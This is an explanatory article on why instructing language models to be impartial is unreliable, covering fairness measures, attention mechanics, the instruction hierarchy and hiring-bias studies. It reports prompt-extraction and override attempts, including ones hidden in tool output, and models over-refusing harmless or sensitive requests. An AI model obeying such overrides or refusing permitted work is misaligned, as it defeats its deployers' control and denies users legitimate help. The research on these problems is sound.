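# Whether language models can be prompted to act impartially, and why control by prompt is unreliable

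## What an instruction to be impartial asks for

An impartiality instruction is a request, written into a language model's input, that the model be fair, neutral, unbiased or even-handed, or that it ignore some fact. It usually sits in the system prompt, the text that a developer or deployer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Such instructions appear in software that screens job applicants, picks the better of two answers or responds to questions about politics. They are easy to write and require no access to the model's internals. Many deployers assume that the instruction, once in place, works for every query the model receives.

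Suppose a technology company receives more than 200 applications for an IT post and can interview ten people. It has a model read each résumé and answer yes or no, and tells it in the system prompt not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models with similar screening prompts. Their anti-bias wording prohibited both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups, and warned of legal trouble in either case. If the model answers yes to the first résumé and gives a sensible reason, the company learns very little, because the model might have answered no to the same résumé under another name, or yes without the instruction. The company also has to decide which of several things it wanted the instruction to do.

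### What a prompt changes

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With s for the system prompt, x for the query, y for the response and θ for the parameters, the model defines a distribution

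p_θ(y | s, x)

and each response is one sample from it. The same résumé with the same prompt can therefore get a yes on one run and a no on the next.

Training changes the model's parameters θ, and so its response to any text. Prompting changes only the input s. Adding "do not discriminate" affects the output only by making some responses more probable and others less so. The instruction is part of the input, like the résumé, and nothing in the model checks the finished answer against it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts guidance on political topics into its own system prompt. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that this can make a substantial difference, but calls it "not a foolproof method".

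### Three meanings of "impartial"

In the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, an agent can be impartial only in a certain respect and towards a certain group. The agent is impartial if which members of the group gain or lose makes no difference to the agent's actions in that respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts this analysis as its starting point and gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. Impartiality requires the professor to choose between job candidates on merit, but to care for the children equally regardless of merit.

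For language models, three ways of filling in the blanks matter most.

**Invariance** means that the output for a query stays the same when only a fact that should not matter changes. If x_A and x_B are one application under two names, invariance requires p(y | s, x_A) = p(y | s, x_B) for every response y. An auditor who sees only decisions can count how often they differ:

flip rate = (number of applications whose decision differs between the names) / (number of applications)

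Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, use this as their main measure of yes-or-no decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage.

**Group parity** means that average outcomes are equal across groups, regardless of what happens in individual cases: P(yes | group A) = P(yes | group B). The difference between the two rates is the parity gap.

**Even-handedness** means giving requests from opposing viewpoints help of equal depth and quality. Let x_L and x_R be mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it, and let y_L and y_R be the model's responses. A grader (a model or person that scores outputs against a written standard) gives each response a quality score q. Even-handedness requires the average of q(y_L) to equal the average of q(y_R). It doesn't require the text to stay the same, since the two essays should differ.

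A small example shows how far apart the first two can be. A company runs 100 applications through its screening assistant twice, once under each of two names, with these results:

| | Yes under second name | No under second name |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes under first name** | 30 | 10 |
| **No under first name** | 10 | 50 |

Each name gets 40 acceptances, so the parity gap is zero. But 20 of the 100 decisions depend on the name, a flip rate of 20%. In general, if b of n applications succeed only under the first name and c succeed only under the second, the gap is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n. The gap cannot exceed the flip rate. So in a matched test like this one, perfect invariance guarantees parity, but a model can reach parity while many of its decisions still depend on the name.

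Even that guarantee fails with real applicants, who differ in more than their names. Suppose a job requires a certificate that 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another have, and the assistant accepts everyone who has it and no one else. Changing an applicant's name never changes the decision, but the parity gap is 20 percentage points.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something close to the 100-application case in *Bias in the Tails*. They had models summarise identical résumés under names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences restating facts and a fourth assessing the candidate's fit for the job. Two of the same models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When they read the résumés directly, they scored some groups consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of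 the summaries, that pattern disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and almost disappeared for Gemma. The system would have passed an audit of group averages, but its flip rate rose. With a pass mark of 6, the share of the 28 possible pairs of names in which one passes and the other fails averaged 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.2% for Gemma, compared with 5.6% and 2.9% on the résumés themselves. Nghiem and colleagues regard this arbitrariness as a harm in itself, even though it disadvantages no group and legal tests for disparate impact would not detect it.

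Sampling makes such numbers harder to interpret. If a model accepts a certain application with probability π whatever the name, two runs disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). At π = 0.4 that is 48%, even though the name has no influence and the invariance equation holds exactly. A flip rate should therefore be compared with how often repeated runs of the identical input disagree. Nghiem and colleagues made a similar comparison for the wording of the assessing sentence. Of the cases where a new name shifted the wording sharply, between 72% and 88% also shifted sharply when only the random seed changed, so much of the apparent sensitivity to names is general instability.

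Morla and colleagues found the reverse in four of their hiring tests. A single candidate's scores varied across names no more than chance would explain, but the average scores still differed slightly in a consistent order, with names suggesting white men at the bottom.

Invariance also requires deciding which facts are irrelevant and which output must stay the same. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities and had five models, including the old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale. The male versions got a higher average salary in every combination of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions differed in descriptive wording ("people manager" for women, "technical lead" for men) as well as in name and pronouns. Where the researchers could detect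 an effect of name, honorific and pronouns, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Whether the rest counts as partiality depends on whether one takes the descriptive phrases as evidence about the candidate. The job lists showed only a slight tilt towards management for men, so auditing them would give a different impression of the same model than auditing the salaries.

Whether a model appears impartial also depends on which versions of an input are compared. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, compares six versions of each résumé that state a gender and ethnicity with a seventh that states neither. Without the seventh, an instruction that made the model harsher on every candidate with a stated identity could appear fair.

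### Refusing, hedging and sounding neutral

Invariance and parity compare outputs with each other and don't measure whether the outputs are useful. A screening assistant that rejects everybody, or one that declines to answer, has a flip rate of zero and a parity gap of zero, so a deployer has to ask for competence separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about people, in which a parent promises an heirloom to one of two sons and then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial, but it is the wrong way to decide because the parent has already made a promise.

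Refusing political requests can be a form of bias, even though it looks safe. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, grant that refusal avoids slanted content and that users understand it at once, but it can also keep a minority from learning its rights, and a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased across its answers as a whole. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more than another.

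Hedging is also distinct from impartiality, since two models can acknowledge opposing views about equally often and still differ widely in even-handedness. When Anthropic compared models on paired political requests, Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of responses and Llama 4 in 31%, but Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness and Llama 4 scored 66%.

OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone so long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. But even flat prose can mislead. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget schools should get and is told only that the current share is 30%. That answer is factual, but some readers will take it as an endorsement of 30%.

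### Whether political neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that no system can be fully neutral in politics, meaning that it favours no viewpoint over others. A commitment to neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Moderates also hold a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles are that people with views of their own produce the training data and rate the responses, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply, since each response is a sample. They conclude that neutrality can only be approximated, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it can be a matter of degree.

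The argument is strongest against neutrality defined as the absence of any position or effect. It is much weaker against neutrality defined by comparing a model's responses. One can check whether a model gives voters in conservative and liberal states the same directions for registering. Fisher and colleagues call this uniform neutrality, one of their eight approximations, and write it as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the system, x the query, and K and L two sets of background facts, such as the user's location. This is the same property as invariance. Under reflective neutrality, another of the eight, the system does nearly the opposite and mirrors each user's own leaning, so an instruction to "be neutral" could mean either.

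The right approximation of impartiality also depends on the query. Fisher and colleagues argue that a question about where to vote needs a plain answer, a contested question of opinion needs a range of reasonable views, and a seriously harmful request needs a refusal. They wanted direct answers to questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, offered a range of views on 68.8% of them. Others may well disagree with Fisher and colleagues about which rights are beyond debate, and that disagreement would support their argument that the boundary is itself political.

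In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes that the people who disagree on an issue should judge whether a model's answer is neutral. Under this standard, which Stray calls "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should say so. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral model is one that never changes anybody's mind, because a developer who trained for that would get a model that withholds good arguments, or lies, to keep users from changing their views.

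*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formula, using a broader question about approval. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of response y to query x. The first step keeps only the responses on the Pareto frontier, those for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second step selects the response from this set with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|. The order matters because an answer that 30% of each side approves of is perfectly balanced, but the first step eliminates it if another answer would satisfy 65% of each. The first step can therefore rule out refusals, which may show no slant but satisfy few people on either side.

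Stray and colleagues then had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs had an average approval of 0.68 from people on the more conservative side and 0.69 from those on the more liberal side. The default answers of GPT 5.4, the model that wrote them, got 0.60 and 0.72. Balance was hardest on abortion, where conservative approval was 26% lower than for an answer that took their side, apparently because some people object to the other side appearing at all. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy, which is partly why the researchers restrict themselves to questions of value. The result still bears on how to write an instruction, because they got balanced answers by prescribing a format, which is much more specific than asking for neutrality.

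### What a single word leaves open

For the screening assistant, "do not discriminate" could mean disregarding the name in each case or accepting an equal share of each group. The certificate example shows that one screener cannot always do both, and the instruction does not specify which to give up. John Stuart Mill described impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case at hand, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls circular. The bare instruction "be impartial" has the same defect. It excludes improper influences without naming any, so the model's training determines which influences it treats as improper.

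*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) provides some evidence of how well training fills gaps of this kind. The researchers took 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some out of the prompt, and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. The outputs often did, but inconsistently, and unstated requirements were more likely to lapse when the model version changed. Stating all the requirements in one prompt did not solve the problem, because models followed long, complex instructions poorly and performance fell.

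A longer instruction can have the same ambiguity. In their anti-bias wording, Karvonen and Marks warn the model against consistently favouring one demographic group, which concerns its decisions on average. They also ask that the demands of the role justify every decision, which concerns each case individually. A model could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Reliability over a range of queries

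Once a deployer has picked a meaning, there is something to measure. Let Q be the query distribution, the whole range of inputs that the deployed model will meet, with how often each kind occurs. Let C(x, y) equal 1 if response y to query x meets the chosen standard and 0 if it does not. The reliability of instruction s in a given model is then the average

R(s) = E[C(x, y)], with x drawn from Q and y sampled from p_θ(y | s, x).

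For invariance, x is a matched pair of inputs and y is the pair of decisions. Group parity has no C for individual cases, so we compute the gap between groups over the whole sample. A model may meet the standard without being told to, so the effect of the instruction is the difference between R(s) and the same quantity measured with the instruction deleted.

A single answer is almost no evidence about R. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, includes a hiring test built around this fact. The candidate for a project manager's job has five years' experience and one successful launch but only an informal certificate, so suitability scores of 3 and 4 out of 5 are equally defensible. Repeatedly giving 3 to one identity group and 4 to another is not defensible, even though each score could be justified on its own.

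A few good answers are weak evidence that a model is following an instruction to be impartial. If changing the applicant's name changes the model's decision on 20% of applications, a deployer who tests five randomly chosen applications under two names has a 33% chance of seeing no change. If an instruction fails on one query in twenty, ten spot checks will find no failures about 60% of the time.

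The figure also depends on the query distribution Q. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic showed any sign of political bias, but it found moderate bias in its models on emotionally charged political prompts. The first figure is low largely because most people do not ask ChatGPT about politics, and even fewer do so in emotionally charged terms. A deployer who puts a model on a forum for political argument has a different query distribution and should expect results closer to the second finding.

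## How an instruction changes what the model writes

### From the instruction's tokens to the answer

When the screening assistant receives an application, software joins the system prompt and the résumé into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position draw on itself and the positions before it. For a given position, the model computes a score a_j for each position j that it can draw on and converts the scores into weights:

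w_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions. It then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token. The words "do not discriminate" therefore affect the answer only through the weights that later positions assign to them, directly or through tokens in between.

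The attention weights add up to 1, so the more attention the rest of the context gets, the less the instruction gets. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their share relative to the rest by e^B. If an instruction has 5% of the attention at some position and e^B is 5, its share rises to about 21%. In 15 tasks on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the instruction worked at least as well with the boost as without it. Too large a boost suppressed details that the model needed for the task. An instruction's effect therefore depends on more than its wording, and it may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

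Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the system prompt comes first, the vectors at its tokens are the same whatever résumé follows. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information those vectors contain. The researchers gave small OLMo-2 models an animal's name with an instruction to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. They saved the internal vectors at the instruction's last token, ran the model again on the animal's name with a filler token in place of the instruction, and pasted the saved vectors in. The correct answer then ranked higher among the model's possible next tokens. The model had evidently summarised the instruction before reading the animal's name, and the summary then influenced which internal pathways processed the name.

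For the screening assistant, this means the summary of "do not discriminate" is the same in every case. It can't include information about how strongly a particular name will sway the decision, so the model can only adjust to the individual case later, while it processes the résumé or writes its answer.

Training determines what those later steps do with the instruction. A base model, trained only to predict text, may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgements of which responses are better. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base models already form the summaries, but that the summaries select pathways only after this further training. Consistent with this, the earlier *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that adding an instruction to a sentence changed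 the attention patterns of the base model LLaMA mainly in its shallower layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, which are LLaMA models trained to follow instructions, the change was larger in the deeper layers, nearer the output.

### Priority among instructions

A recruiter using the screening assistant might type "we'd prefer someone young", which conflicts with a system prompt that prohibits discrimination. The attention formula doesn't give the system prompt precedence, so developers have to train the model to prioritize it over the recruiter's message.

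*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI first trained a model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rank instructions by their source. System messages ranked above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools such as web search. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, though the model also refused some harmless requests.

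Models from late 2024 still gave system messages only weak priority over user messages. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with conflicting formatting rules, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models followed such rules 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given only one. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate on the simpler prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%. The models also had strong defaults, such as a preference for lowercase text, and they often followed these regardless of which message had priority. Such a default is a closer parallel to bias than a conflicting instruction is, because it comes from training rather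 than from a request in the conversation.

Newer models do much better. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions while a second model kept rewriting user or tool messages to make it break them. A short program checked each response. On a separate test of conflicts between system and user, the model's success rate rose from 84% to 95%. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system's requirement over the user's request in 84.6% of cases on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. When the conflicting instructions were hidden in tool output, where a manipulative résumé might appear, the models kept to the user's task in 69.6% of cases on average.

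Wording made a large difference in these tests. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore override attempts, average compliance on a shared set of conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models also obeyed a ban on one particular tool more often (89.5% of the time) than a ban on all tools (53.2%). Even a well-trained ranking of instructions may fail under pressure, because a model can internally give too much weight to the lower-ranked request, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

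Suppose, however, that the ranking worked perfectly. Guo and colleagues define it as a process of elimination. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses. Let C_i be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, taking the highest level first. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any response satisfies both, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

An instruction not to reveal a PIN rules out every response that contains the PIN. "Do not discriminate" prohibits a pattern across applications, such as different answers to the same résumé under two names. It doesn't rule out either yes or no for a single résumé, because either could be fair. Ranking instructions perfectly by priority would stop the recruiter's request for someone young from overriding the system prompt. It would not remove a preference that the model acquired in training, because that preference isn't an instruction at any level.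 The training method of Guo and colleagues also doesn't train impartiality directly, since a program can check whether a response contains a PIN but not whether a single yes is fair.

### A schematic model of overcorrection

A little algebra with log-odds shows what can go wrong when an instruction acts against a bias. If p is the probability of a yes, the log-odds of a yes are ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when p = 0.50, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. This scale suits language models because they compute a score z for each possible token and convert the scores to probabilities with the same exponential formula as in attention. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the log-odds of a yes equal z_yes − z_no.

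The following model is schematic. It is a simplification for reasoning about outputs and doesn't describe the machinery inside a real system:

log-odds of yes = m(x) + b(x) + δ(s)

Here m(x) is the contribution of the candidate's merits, b(x) is the bias towards a favoured name and δ(s) is the effect of the instruction. Suppose three candidates each have m(x) = 0, which gives each a 0.50 chance of a yes on merit alone. Their names add different amounts of bias, because a name may matter more in one résumé than in another. The instruction subtracts a constant 1.0 whenever the favoured name appears.

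| Bias b(x) | Chance of yes without instruction | Remainder after subtracting 1.0 | Chance of yes with instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.8 | 0.31 | Reversal |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 | Success |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Shortfall |

The reversal in the top row is an overcorrection. An instruction against a bias pushes the output past neutral, so the previously favoured name becomes a disadvantage. Researchers have measured such reversals after telling models to ignore information they had been given. A correction of fixed size is enough to explain this, because it overshoots when the bias is small and leaves some of the bias in place when it is large.

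The average chance of a yes in the fourth column is 0.51, almost the same as the 0.50 that the candidates would average on merit. An audit of group averages would therefore pass this instruction, although two of the three candidates are still better or worse off because of their names. Invariance would require δ to equal −b(x) in every case, so the correction would have to vary with the query. The model would need some internal measure of how much the name was swaying it in each résumé, and an instruction worded the same for every applicant can't supply that.

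An instruction can also fail by subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds for every application, whatever the name. The favoured version then has log-odds of m + b − 1 and the other version m − 1, so the model is harsher on both, but the difference between them is still b. An instruction to be "strict and objective" could have this effect, and a deployer who saw more rejections might mistake them for greater impartiality.

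The effect in percentage points also depends on the starting probability. A shift of −1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but it moves 0.95 only to 0.87. If the deployer has the software always take the most probable answer, to avoid randomness, the drop from 0.95 to 0.87 changes no decision, whereas the drop from 0.55 to 0.31 in the table turns a yes into a no. An instruction will therefore look powerful when tested on borderline candidates and useless when tested on candidates the model strongly favours, even if the shift is the same for both.

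### Evidence for and against a constant shift

The effect of a prompt on a yes-or-no answer can always be written as a change in log-odds. Treating that change as roughly the same across queries is an assumption, which research on related kinds of input partly supports.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. The researchers pushed its answers towards a personality such as narcissism by putting examples of such answers in the context and by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The two effects added up in log-odds, and a formula that assumes this predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. As the push grew, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, changing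 little at first, then abruptly, then little again. The experiment used small models, and its prompts contained examples rather than instructions.

Simple addition failed in a study of outside evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, showed models a proposed answer, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). They compared each model's preference between two answers before and after, measured in log-odds, and found that

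final preference = weight × original preference + push from the evidence

with a weight between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic. The new text shrank the existing preference as well as adding a push of its own. If impartiality instructions worked this way, they would remove more from a large bias than from a small one, which would be an improvement on the table above. But they might shrink the influence of merit too. With a weight of 0.5 and no push, a strong candidate at 2.0 and a weak one at −2.0 would end up at 1.0 and −1.0. Kawada and Kellis studied proposed answers, so whether instructions have this effect is an open question.

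The closest evidence about system prompts comes from refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under system prompts that emphasised different things, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. A prompt that raises refusals of unsafe requests might have made the model better at recognising them, or merely readier to refuse anything. To separate the two, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones that it refuses, and let z convert a share to its position on the standard normal curve. Then

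d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily in general. These measures use the normal curve instead of the log-odds curve, but the two have nearly the same shape, so changing c with d′ fixed is equivalent to a constant shift.

System prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. All 13 models were readier to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusing (average c of 0.302) than under prompts that emphasised answering (0.553). Effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and differed in direction between models. Replacing vague wording with explicit rules and a default for uncertain cases lowered average c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed average d′, which rose from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with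 those average values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

These results apply to fairness only by analogy, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested no decisions about people. They also tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models. Still, an impartiality instruction has to change how the model distinguishes between cases, which these prompts did least reliably. The model has to decide on merit and ignore the name, and making it more or less willing to say yes in general will not achieve that.

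An instruction's effects don't simply add up inside the language model. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues pasted in the instruction's vectors from two layers together, the effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The schematic additive model is therefore useful for predicting patterns in outputs, such as reversals alongside shortfalls, but a δ measured on a few queries can't be applied to the rest.

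### How large the effect of a system prompt can be

Prompts may still have a strong effect. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) compares how several models behave without a system prompt and with the one they have on claude.ai, the company's consumer service. One test consists of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout.

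| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) | 38 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 27 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) | 24 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) | 8 |

The gain is well outside the error margins for the first three models, but the margins overlap for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so those don't explain the difference. In a similar test on child safety, Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on claude.ai, at 85% (± 4) compared with 92% (± 3), while Sonnet 5's score rose from 88% to 96%. A developer who tested only one of these models or subjects would have formed the wrong expectation about the others.

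The gain was also uneven within the subject of self-harm. Sonnet 5 tended to introduce a diagnostic label, usually depression, that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic had seen the same tendency in Fable 5, but found that the system prompt corrected it less well in Sonnet 5. The prompt did mitigate Sonnet 5's tendency to give details relevant to a method of suicide after an earlier sign of distress. The fault that remains can't be identified from the overall score of 90%.

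In Anthropic's tests of single requests on claude.ai, the prompt raised Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.65% to 99.20%, but it also raised the rate of refusing acceptable requests on sensitive subjects from 0.59% to 1.54%. In log-odds, the shift towards caution is about 1.5 for the harmful requests and 1.0 for the acceptable ones. The prompt distinguished between them to some extent, but much of its effect looks like a general increase in caution.

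The self-harm results show that text in a system prompt can greatly change a current model's behaviour, even over several turns with a difficult user. This is a reason to take impartiality instructions seriously. But the company that trained the model wrote the claude.ai prompt and included specific safety instructions, so a deployer's single sentence about fairness may have far less effect.

Impartiality also differs from caution in its target. In a conversation about self-harm, a stronger push towards caution usually improves the score, and a separate test measures the unnecessary refusals it causes. But an impartial decision lies between two errors, favouring a group and disfavouring it. In the schematic model, raising the correction from 1.0 to 2.0 would remove the bias for the candidate at 2.0, but it would reverse the bias for the candidate at 1.0 and worsen the existing reversal for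 the candidate at 0.2.

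## Instructions not to discriminate, in simple tests and in realistic ones

### Early successes

Early evidence on impartiality instructions was encouraging. Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) summarises experiments by Deep Ganguli and colleagues on models of different sizes. Without any instruction, larger models showed more bias than smaller ones on questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Asking for an unbiased answer that avoided stereotypes reduced the bias, and reduced it more in larger models. The method seemed to work well for models with more than 22 billion parameters that had also been trained on human feedback.

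The researchers compared the bare question with two other prompts. One added the instruction, and the other also asked the model to describe, before answering, how it might follow it. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes of age, disability, nationality and other traits, the instruction alone substantially reduced biased answers. In another test, a law professor asks the model whether to admit an applicant to a class, and only the applicant's race changes. When told not to base the decision on race, models could favor admission at equal rates across races.

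Anthropic counted it as an advantage that nobody had to define fairness for the model, since older machine-learning methods need a mathematical definition. But a third test, on which pronouns a model assigns to occupations, showed that someone still has to choose what counts as fair. The researchers could steer models towards any of three results that are each fair in some sense: pronouns that matched the real share of women in each job, gender-neutral pronouns, or a random choice of pronoun.

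Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, extended the method to a much wider range of decisions. They had a language model draft questions that a decision-maker might ask about a person, such as whether to grant parole, approve a mortgage or make a job offer. They kept 70 of the 96 drafts, and in all of these "yes" was the good outcome for the person. Filling in nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in all. They then recorded the probability that Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model of the time, assigned to "yes".

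Their discrimination score is a difference in log-odds. For a group g, it is roughly

score(g) = average over decisions of [log-odds of yes for g − log-odds of yes for a white man of 60]

A score of 0 means no discrimination on average, and a score of 1 would raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were weaker when the question gave a name than when it stated the group.

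The researchers tried about ten additions to the prompt. In some, they stressed that it was "really important" that demographics not influence the decision, with one, two or four repetitions of "really". In others, they told the model that discrimination was illegal, ruled out affirmative action, or asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias. In the most elaborate, they said that the profile included personal details because of a "technical quirk" and that the law barred using them, and they asked the model to imagine the profile without them.

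That last addition and the reminder about illegality worked best. They brought the average score down to about 0.15, which is equivalent to raising a probability of 0.50 to 0.54. The resulting decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions removed most of the measured discrimination without making the model give everybody the same answer, and they left its other judgements largely intact.

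Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in other styles, such as a bulleted list or emotional language. The direction of the bias stayed the same, but its size varied across the styles about as much as across the anti-discrimination instructions. They warned that real users might supply longer documents, such as résumés, and that this could change the results.

### Adding the details of a real job

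*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks, shows how much such details can matter. The researchers took just over 100 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- The **legal reminder** says in two sentences that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal and that the employer wants no political bias either.
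- The **two-way ban**, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, is the wording that forbids favouring as well as disfavouring disadvantaged groups.
- The **assumption check** tells the model to look for hidden assumptions and to ask whether a missing requirement is truly necessary for the job.
- The **long statement** sets out principles of fair hiring in three paragraphs.

The simple prompts resembled those of earlier studies. The realistic ones added a company's name, sometimes the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10% or so.

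The table gives the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates, in percentage points, when models answered only yes or no. A positive number means Black candidates had the higher rate. The first two columns average over the four instructions, and the others show each instruction separately, with the text from Meta's careers page.

| Model | Simple, average | Meta, average | Legal reminder | Two-way ban | Assumption check | Long statement |
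|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

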